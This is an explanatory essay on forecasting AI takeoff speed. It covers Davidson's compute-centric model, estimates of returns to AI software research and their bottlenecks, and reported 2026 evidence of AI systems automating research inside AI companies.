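Three factors multiply to give the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. Software efficiency would then double about every 2.2 years, and world spending on AI chips about every three. The computing power that a dollar buys would also double every three years at first, then faster. Meanwhile, the share of the world's chips available to the largest training run would roughly triple each year until it reached a cap.

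Together these factors raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by 0.4 once the share of chips stops growing. At an average of 0.5, the journey takes

4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

Takeoff would last that long if people used the new AI systems only for demonstrations. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raised the figure to about 12 years. Davidson then let AI do part of the research, which lowered the figure to about 5 years.

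Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in AI research. Human researchers can now spend all their time on the other half, which doubles output as long as AI keeps up with its own share. AI can also do much more work on its tasks than people did, which Davidson guessed could raise output by up to another factor of four. In general, automating a fraction *a* of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *a*) and at most 1/(1 − *a*)³. That is 1.25 to 2 times at 20% automation, 2 to 8 times at 50%, and 4 to 64 times at 75%. The exponent of 3 reflects a guess about how much the remaining human tasks limit total output.

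A toy calculation gives nearly the same time saving as the simulation. Let x be the fraction of the journey to full automation that remains, and suppose x shrinks by 1 per unit of time without AI's help. The last 80% then takes 0.8 units. If AI makes progress 1/x times as fast, the time is the integral of x from 0 to 0.8, which is 0.8²/2 = 0.32 units. AI's help shortens the last 80% by a factor of 2.5, and 12 ÷ 2.5 is about 5.

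### The results

To allow for uncertainty, Epoch ran the simulation 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. It redrew any set that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI R&D. This ruled out large gaps in runs where AGI needed little computing power, so the median gap fell to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about 4 years. Some draws also made AI research easier to automate than other work, which reduced the median takeoff to about 3 years.

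The table gives the number of years from 20% to 100%, assuming AI reaches 100% by 2100. In the "AI R&D" columns, these percentages are the share of research on AI software and chips that AI could automate.

| Percentile | Simulation: whole economy | Simulation: AI R&D | Davidson's beliefs: whole economy | Davidson's beliefs: AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
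| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

Takeoff looks slower when measured in AI R&D because the measurement starts earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's work, it may already have automated most of AI research and be improving quickly.

Davidson used his own judgment to adjust the simulation's results. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because AI ability might jump instead of rising smoothly with effective compute. He estimated about a 6% chance of a jump somewhere around the human level that would equal more than ten years of earlier progress. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in putting AI to use and for tedious work such as gathering data.

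Christiano had argued in 2018 that takeoff would be continuous and therefore probably slow. Davidson agreed that it would probably be continuous but found that it could still be very fast. He estimated that, even without any jump, takeoff had about a 15% chance of lasting less than a year and a 60% chance of lasting less than five years.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. He spent less effort on this claim than on the years before AGI, and most of it rests on a short calculation. By his estimate, software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If AGI makes software research ten times as fast, a year brings ten doublings:

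2^10 = 1,024.

Developers could then run about a thousand times as many AGIs on the same chips, or train a much more capable AI.

The chips used to train an AGI could then run many copies of it as workers. If a training run of 10^36 FLOP lasts about four months, or 10^7 seconds, it uses 10^29 FLOP per second. Davidson assumed that running one AGI takes 10^16 FLOP per second, so the same chips could run 10^13 copies, or ten trillion. He warned that if AGI needed less than about 10^28 FLOP to train, there might be too few copies to speed up research much.

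The thousand-fold figure depends heavily on how fast software was improving to begin with. Elsewhere in the model, Davidson conservatively assumed that the efficiency of software for training AGI had been doubling only every 2.5 years. At ten times that speed, it would double four times in a year, a 16-fold gain. But software efficiency has been tripling each year, and at ten times that speed it would grow about 59,000-fold in a year.

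The calculation also assumes that research stays ten times as fast, even though improvements get harder to find. That requires r, the number of doublings in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, to be exactly 1. The table shows what other values of r would imply if the first doubling took 1.2 months, AI did all the work, and extra researchers did not duplicate each other's efforts.

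| r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102 years |
| 0.8 | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 1 year |
| 1.25 | 7 months |

Davidson's model used 1.25, which he based on what he called a shaky estimate of past spending. Even at 0.8, software would become about 70 times as efficient in the first year. At 0.5, it would become only 11 times as efficient, and progress would soon become very slow. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson described the evidence from image recognition as borderline, with each doubling taking slightly less than twice the effort of the last. He added that the data were noisy and might not apply to AGI.

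Davidson thought the strongest objection was that researchers have to wait for experiments. AI research often requires large test runs that last weeks or months, and more thinking doesn't make the chips faster. He suggested ways around this, such as catching bugs before a run starts, stopping a run once the answer is clear, and learning more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from far smaller models, which is evidence that small experiments can be informative. But one reader of the talk pointed out that academic and open-source researchers vastly outnumber those at the leading companies and still achieve less, presumably because they have less computing power. That is evidence that computing power is a bottleneck, even if those researchers also differ in other ways.

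Another delay comes from training each new model. Davidson replied that when software is improving fast enough, a company can shorten the training run. If a three-month run would deliver a 10,000-fold gain in effective compute, a one-month run would still deliver a gain of about 3,300-fold. Companies can also improve how a model uses tools or checks its answers without training a new one.

Davidson sounded more cautious in the talk than in the report. He called tenfold faster software progress "a real possibility" and said that nobody knew how research would respond to so much extra labour. He and Houlden later put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%. At recent growth rates, three years of progress multiplies effective compute about 1,200-fold, which is close to the ten doublings in the 2023 calculation. Their estimate therefore makes the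 2023 result look fairly likely, but far from certain.

### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

When Davidson replaced his median training requirement with a much lower one, AGI came sooner and takeoff was also faster.

| Median FLOP to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Median year of full automation | Median takeoff, whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^36 | 2043 | 2.9 years |
| 10^31 | 2034 | 1.7 years |

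Short timelines suggest a faster takeoff for two reasons. If AGI is only a few orders of magnitude beyond existing systems, the distance from 20% to 100% must be smaller still. And if AGI comes soon, the largest training run will still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a company can cross much of the distance by buying or renting more of them.

Davidson also accepted that a slow takeoff brings AGI forward, despite the apparent contradiction. If the difficulty of AGI stays fixed, a larger gap means useful AI arrives earlier and has longer to speed up research. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years at the same difficulty delayed full automation by about three years. How timelines relate to takeoff speed therefore depends on why AGI comes early. Evidence that AGI is easier to build points to a fast takeoff, while evidence that weaker AI is already speeding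 up research points to a slower one.

The median date of 2043 was ten years earlier than Bio Anchors' 2053, though both used the same guesses about how much computing power AGI needs. The largest difference was that Davidson allowed for AI speeding up research before AGI, which brought the date forward by about six years in his best-guess scenario. Faster growth in spending brought it forward by about two more. He also considered letting a weaker model think for longer instead of training a stronger one. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Including this trade-off brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

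### Limitations

Davidson listed the model's main simplifications. It treats ability as improving continuously with effective compute, so it leaves out sudden breakthroughs. It also has no separate input for data or the simulated environments in which AI practises tasks. Takeoff would be slower if these take a long time to build, and could be faster if AI can produce them quickly.

In the model, AI also starts doing each task as soon as it can. Real delays in adoption would postpone weak AI's help with research, which would slow takeoff. But companies might take longer to adopt weak AI than strong AI, which would make the change more abrupt.

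The outside reviewer thought that making the gap smaller, as Davidson had partly done, could not represent these delays in the model. Software progress can approach infinite speed in the equations only if the delay between an improvement and its use approaches zero. Ord later made a similar argument about generation times.

The reviewer's most technical criticism concerned software. Davidson multiplied software efficiency by computing power, so a better algorithm gives the same advantage at every scale. The reviewer cited measurements comparing transformers, the kind of network used in GPT models, with an older design called LSTM. The older network needed computing power proportional to the transformer's raised to the power 1.18, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would increase that advantage by a factor of

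(10^12)^0.18 ≈ 150.

This implied that the model underestimated software progress, especially on the hardest tasks. Later data on algorithms supported this conclusion, as the comparison of Bio Anchors with measured growth showed.

Some of the model's behaviour is an accident of its design. Suppose someone raises the training requirement for AGI from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP but leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32. The first 5% of automation should be no easier than before. But the code calculates the 5% requirement from the gap between the other two, so the requirement falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 FLOP. Investors in the simulation then recognise AI's economic potential about two and a half years earlier. This is a reason not to trust small differences between scenarios, though it doesn't undermine the basic method of dividing distance by speed.

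The reviewer also wanted Davidson to test the model, for example by starting it in 2012 and checking its predictions for the next ten years. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, but still thought it close to the best anyone could do with this method. The reviewer thought new tricks, such as having a model reason step by step, might bring AGI within the decade. Reasoning models did speed up progress from 2024, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers them too small a break to be the kind of new paradigm that would make forecasts from computing power useless.

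### The model and the evidence since 2023

Davidson was much too conservative about how fast effective compute would grow. The measured rate is 10.7-fold, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, a year, about twice the average speed in his simple calculation. At that rate, crossing a gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take 3.9 years without help from AI. If AI's help shortened that by the same factor of 2.5, takeoff would last about a year and a half.

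Alexander noted in February 2026 that AI had barely begun to improve itself. The faster growth so far therefore came mostly from people and money, and is little evidence about the feedback loop that makes Davidson's takeoff accelerate. Part of that growth can't last, because spending cannot keep rising this fast. The error also doesn't affect the distance, which remains a guess. Nobody has measured what share of the economy's tasks AI could readily automate, so it is unclear whether takeoff as Davidson defines it has begun.

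Later forecasters kept Davidson's idea that AI would speed up its own development but changed other parts of the model. In a review of GATE, a model from Epoch AI, Greenblatt thought it was better than Davidson's at showing how companies could invest their earnings from automation in more chip factories. GATE still estimates the computing power needed for AGI as Bio Anchors did, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The AI Futures Project instead uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, which partly replaces a guess about brains with measurements of what AI can do.

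Davidson correctly expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, because the research is mostly done on computers, produces plenty of data, and faces few regulations. AI researchers also know the work and have a strong reason to automate it. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, he expected it to have automated 20–40% of AI research and made that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

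By one estimate, AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026, which is within that range. If AI had just passed the 20% mark at that point, Davidson's median takeoff would end in late 2029. But the estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. If AI is even better at research, relative to other work, than Davidson expected, it could produce the same speed-up while able to do much less than 20% of other work.

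In his talk at Anthropic, Davidson proposed that companies treat a doubling of the pace of software progress as a warning sign. Under his proposal, a company should pause if it makes three years of progress, measured at the 2020–2023 rate, in less than 18 months, unless it has protections such as outside oversight and security against theft by governments. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, which is close to that threshold.

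The effect on the wider economy has been far smaller, as Davidson also expected. He thought it would take about ten years to go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, even if AI became able to do them all in about three years. Workers and companies that stood to lose would resist, and people would be cautious about letting machines make decisions. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined yearly revenue rate of $100 billion, 1% of the $10 trillion a year that AI could add at the 20% mark. Revenue understates AI's usefulness, since customers keep much of the benefit. A company that can automate its own research may also prefer improving its best model to selling it, in which case economic statistics would give little warning of a takeoff.

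## Historical data on whether AI research would accelerate

Davidson's simulation used what he called a shaky estimate of 1.25 for r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is above 1, fully automated AI research speeds up by itself, unless a shortage of something else, such as chips for experiments, holds it back. Other researchers have since tried to measure r from past data.

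### Diminishing returns in other fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, found that steady progress had required more and more research in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Shulman used its chip data in 2023. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues infer from its findings that a fixed number of researchers in such industries would make slower and slower progress.

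That doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the number of AI researchers would grow with each improvement in software. The chip data even imply an r of about 4.8. But Bloom and colleagues measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. As Chan and colleagues point out, r is lower if only the labour grows, which is what would happen in a software intelligence explosion.

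Tamay Besiroglu applied similar methods to machine learning, and Shulman relied on some of that work for his guess about software. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho compared ways of estimating such returns in *Estimating Idea Production*. Whitfill and Wu (2025) write in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the 2024 paper found the returns in software might have been high enough for an explosion, but that its evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

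One obstacle is that most areas of AI have no yearly record of software quality. Computer chess is an exception, because its programs have ratings going back many years. For language models, researchers usually have only an average rate of improvement. Many combinations of λ (how much extra researchers help) and β (how fast ideas get harder to find) fit a single average rate equally well, so researchers can estimate the ratio r = λ/β more precisely than either number.

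### Estimates for AI software

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) has the most recent detailed estimates, which cover computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured input by the number of papers published in each field, a proxy for the number of researchers that gives more weight to productive ones. They measured output by software efficiency, which is based on how much computing power a model needs to reach a given performance.

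The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Their intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which include both strong acceleration and a fairly quick fizzle.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different input for language models, based on OpenAI's own growth since 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, because it makes up about two-thirds of research spending. In natural logarithms,

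r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Replacing papers with company inputs therefore moves the central estimate for language models from 1.9 to just below the threshold.

Neither measure of research inputs is right. A count of language-model papers misses ideas from other areas, such as the transformer's "residual connections", which owe a lot to work on computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out the academic research that the company builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r. But outside ideas may matter less than this suggests, because many of them might not work at the scale of the largest models.

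The output has problems too. Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, though reasoning models may have sped it up. They also left out most improvements made after a model's main training, such as better use of tools. Including these improvements might raise r.

### Why the past may mislead

The most serious problem with the historical estimates of r, which Shulman had warned about, is that part of the apparent software progress came from the enormous growth in computing power throughout the period. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower.

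Ho and Whitfill made a rough correction for this. They assumed that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, so doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26. Under this assumption, r is divided by three. The central estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.63, and even the top of the interval for language models falls to 1.07. This correction makes an explosion look unlikely, so the case for one depends heavily on how well labour can replace computing power.

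The equation itself may also fail. Economists designed it for economies whose inputs and outputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas AI labour could grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. It sets no limit on how much researchers can achieve at once, and it implies that infinitely many of them would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill note that no number of copies of the best AI researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes.

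### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how the pace of progress would change. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Under full automation, the growth rate of software efficiency, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues rounded this up to nine and assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace. The total is

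4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After about a year and a half, then, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does now.

The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, and assumes that r stays the same while software becomes hundreds of times more efficient. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of their work. Ho and Whitfill consider that unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of the two exponents is reliable even if the individual values are not, but the 17-month figure depends on the difference between the exponents.

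The table keeps the ratio at 1.39 and varies λ. Its last column starts from the slower pace that Ho and Whitfill used, a tripling each year, so the first doubling takes 7.6 months.

| λ | β | Gain in efficiency needed | Time to tenfold speed, first doubling 4.5 months | Time to tenfold speed, first doubling 7.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 370-fold | 17 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 3,900-fold | 23 months | 39 months |
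| 0.5 | 0.36 | 15 million-fold | 44 months | 74 months |

With a more believable λ of 1, acceleration still takes only two to three years. With a λ of 0.5, it takes four to six years and might never reach tenfold, because the required gain in software efficiency exceeds the lowest limit that Davidson and Houlden considered.

Chan and colleagues made their estimate too slow by assuming that progress would start at today's pace, as if the automated workforce were at first no more productive than the present human one. If companies could immediately run millions of good AI researchers, progress would jump at the start.

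### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, and an automated workforce would have to share a limited number of chips. This limit could stop an intelligence explosion, depending on whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. AI researchers might, for instance, think longer about each experiment and run fewer of them. If they are complements, each idea needs its own large experiment, and extra researchers have to wait for chips.

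Economists measure how easily labour and computing power can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies raise the ratio of computing power to labour by σ%. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. The table shows how much total research effort would grow if labour grew and computing power did not, assuming the two start with equal weight.

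| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | 3,200 | no limit |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, effort keeps growing with labour, and progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, as in the usual condition. When σ is below 1, effort has an upper limit. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion then requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They find that implausible, because human researchers could then have produced an explosion on their own.

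To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. These changes implied a σ of 2.58, so computing power and researchers looked like strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power differently, by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. On this measure, σ was −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

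The same data give the first row of the table or the last, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose better software halves the computing power needed to train a given model. A company can then run twice as many experiments on models of that quality. But if it uses the same chips to train a better model, and has to test new ideas on models equally large, it can run no more experiments than before.

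The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had a figure that put OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 at a third of its training computing power, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The finding of substitutes is also less stable than the paper suggests. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

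*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes research at the University of Chicago on whether algorithms can advance without more chips. By Josephson's summary, the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test, which supports the pessimistic result. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size experiment. A fixed advantage of this kind wouldn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small experiments would.

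Mild complementarity between compute and labour would still allow a large speed-up. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula equivalent to a σ of 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as it is now, so a year's progress at the present rate would take 12 days. Acceleration would eventually stop at that limit.

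The ceiling itself depends on the starting balance between chips and labour. A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal employee. Bob could apply the same formula and conclude that billions of superintelligences would work only about 30 times as fast as he does. That seems far too low for a world with so many idle chips. The formula assumes a particular balance between chips and labour, and since the number of chips has been growing much faster than the number of staff, it would be a coincidence if companies had exactly that balance today. If they are already short of good researchers relative to chips, the ceiling is higher.

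### Retraining and other work that takes time

Large training runs can last three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new run, progress could not speed up much, no matter how many researchers a company had.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, extends Davidson's earlier reply that better software lets companies shorten their training runs. If runs keep getting shorter, progress can keep accelerating. Suppose software becomes four times as efficient during a three-month run. The company could train the next model for another three months with four times the effective compute, or for six weeks with twice the effective compute. If it always chooses the shorter run, and each fourfold gain arrives in half the time of the last, the runs take three months, six weeks, three weeks and so on.

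In this example, half of the doublings in efficiency go into shortening training runs and half into better models, so retraining slows the explosion considerably but doesn't prevent it. It is unknown how short the runs can get. Ord's analysis of generation times implies that if they reach a minimum length, progress settles at a high but steady rate.

A related constraint is the difficulty of making millions of researchers useful at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers it hires, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time. Trammell calls such tools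 "parallelization technology" and argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the tools or the researchers.

AI research has the same problem in two forms. Parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts, and only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten the time this takes. AIs doing research also have to avoid duplicating each other's work and combine their results. That should be easier for them than for people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

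Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how quickly the tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, they make no difference.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

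Hardly anyone has measured which case applies to AI. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so historical estimates of r contain little information about this brake.

### Tasks that resist automation

Even a small amount of remaining human work can limit how much research speeds up. If people still have to do tasks that take 10% of the time, research becomes at most ten times as fast, even if the other 90% becomes instantaneous.

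The limit rises as automation continues. If the human share halves every year, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then 40. This is the basic reason a bottleneck need not prevent acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Its model is much more general: progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

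This result shows more about what could happen than about how likely it is. The simulation includes feedback from hardware and the wider economy, so it doesn't show that software alone would be enough. Nobody knows whether the hardest tasks will be automated fast enough, because no data show which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will slow the rest. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, identifies the same gap for research in general. The benefit of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

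A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article thought that people should study these tasks directly instead of estimating r, for example by asking whether AI can learn from little data, cope with unfamiliar situations and keep learning during a job. This is a sensible addition, since an estimate of r describes what happens after full automation and can't be used to predict when, or whether, AI will reach that point.

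Automation may also speed up only part of the technology. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. AI is good at improving kernels because a program can quickly check the result. But if a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed. Similarly, if two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one of them 100 times cheaper cuts the total cost only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining parts.

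### Data

Chan and colleagues report a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress.

Training on problems whose answers a program can check already makes up for part of the data shortage, and it suits AI research particularly well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that most past progress in algorithms has reduced the amount of data needed. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage.

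Ho and Whitfill point out that much of what researchers call software progress may come from better data. If so, AI programmers would contribute less than the measured trend suggests, unless AI could also improve the data, for example by filtering it or building new practice problems.

For these reasons, a data shortage is more likely to limit an intelligence explosion to certain abilities than to prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. The first kind could accelerate without the second, because the feedback loop depends only on the first. The result would fall short of superintelligence, because AI would improve slowly at work where good data are scarce.

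### The strength of the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI now helps research enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their calculation, progress would accelerate only if each extra point on the index made AI research 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, each point has made it around 9% more productive.

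Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Each point raises research productivity by about 9%, so a doubling makes research about 1.5 times as productive. The feedback loop would need a gain of about 1.9 times to sustain itself, so it is too weak, though it has been getting stronger.

The threshold depends on r. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 1. With the 1.9 that Ho and Whitfill obtained from counting papers, the threshold would be only 8%, and the loop, at 9%, would already have passed it. With 0.63, the same estimate after the correction for computing power, the threshold would be 24%. The 9% is also uncertain, since it comes from reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks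 overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What company data would decide

A shortage of computing power for experiments is the obstacle most likely to prevent a software intelligence explosion, even if the returns to software research (r) look high enough for one. Retraining, coordination and hard tasks would more likely slow it than prevent it. Any of them could stop it under stricter conditions, and AI companies hold most of the evidence on whether those conditions apply.

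| Brake | Prevents sustained acceleration if | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | r is below 1 | Growth of software efficiency and of each research input |
| Computing power | Experiments must grow with the largest models, and labour can't replace them | What teams achieve with different computing budgets |
| Retraining | Runs can't become much shorter | Length of training runs over time |
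| Coordination | Extra AI researchers mostly duplicate work | Progress made by groups of agents of different sizes |
| Hard tasks | A fixed share of essential work stays with people | Share of technical advances made by AI |
| Data | Most progress needs data that only people can supply | Spending on data, and tests of old algorithms on new data |

Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that companies spend on running AI researchers. Their alternative measure of AI's contribution multiplies this share by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which describes how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies. To reach the 15% threshold by that method, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. The present estimate of 9% would correspond to 30–60%. A company could show whether that range is roughly correct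 by publishing its own share.

Experiments would give better evidence than accounts. A company could randomly give some teams more staff and others more chips, and compare what they discover. Since that is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of the staff, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. The most important experiment for the dispute about computing power would test whether a discovery made on small models still works at the largest scale. It is also the hardest, because it requires a training run at that scale, which only a few companies can afford.

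If software alone can't sustain acceleration, AI could still speed up chip design and production. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because companies need years to build factories. If something stops the software loop, the takeoff could therefore take years instead of months and still lead to superintelligence.

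## AI research done by AI inside the companies

In 2023, the third step of the argument, in which AI does the work of improving AI, was almost entirely hypothetical. Programmers at AI companies used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their editors. By 2026, they were giving whole tasks to agents, which ran code themselves and handed hours of work to other agents.

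Shulman thought this would matter once AI's contribution to research approached that of the human staff, which would double the pace of software progress. Most figures that companies publish describe AI's share of the work rather than its effect on that pace.

### AI's share of the work

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits in January 2025. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's code and automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

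A second figure covers research as well as programming. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and engineering tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). The 26% is the share at level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. Over 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, and none of it reached level 5.

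The grading is a weakness, since a Claude model assessed how much Claude had contributed. But slightly inflated grades can't explain a rise from about 1% to 26% within half a year.

Google and OpenAI have published vaguer statements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI generates half of Google's new code. Google told METR that its staff use AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work involving code, technical design or research ideas. OpenAI told METR that nearly every part of the company uses AI, and that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Neither company's statement to METR indicates how much AI speeds up the work.

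### How well AI does research tasks

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program is, so it is a poor guide to real training runs, but the comparison between models is fair.

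In a more ambitious experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells, which is a small example of the kind of difficulty that could stop a software intelligence explosion.

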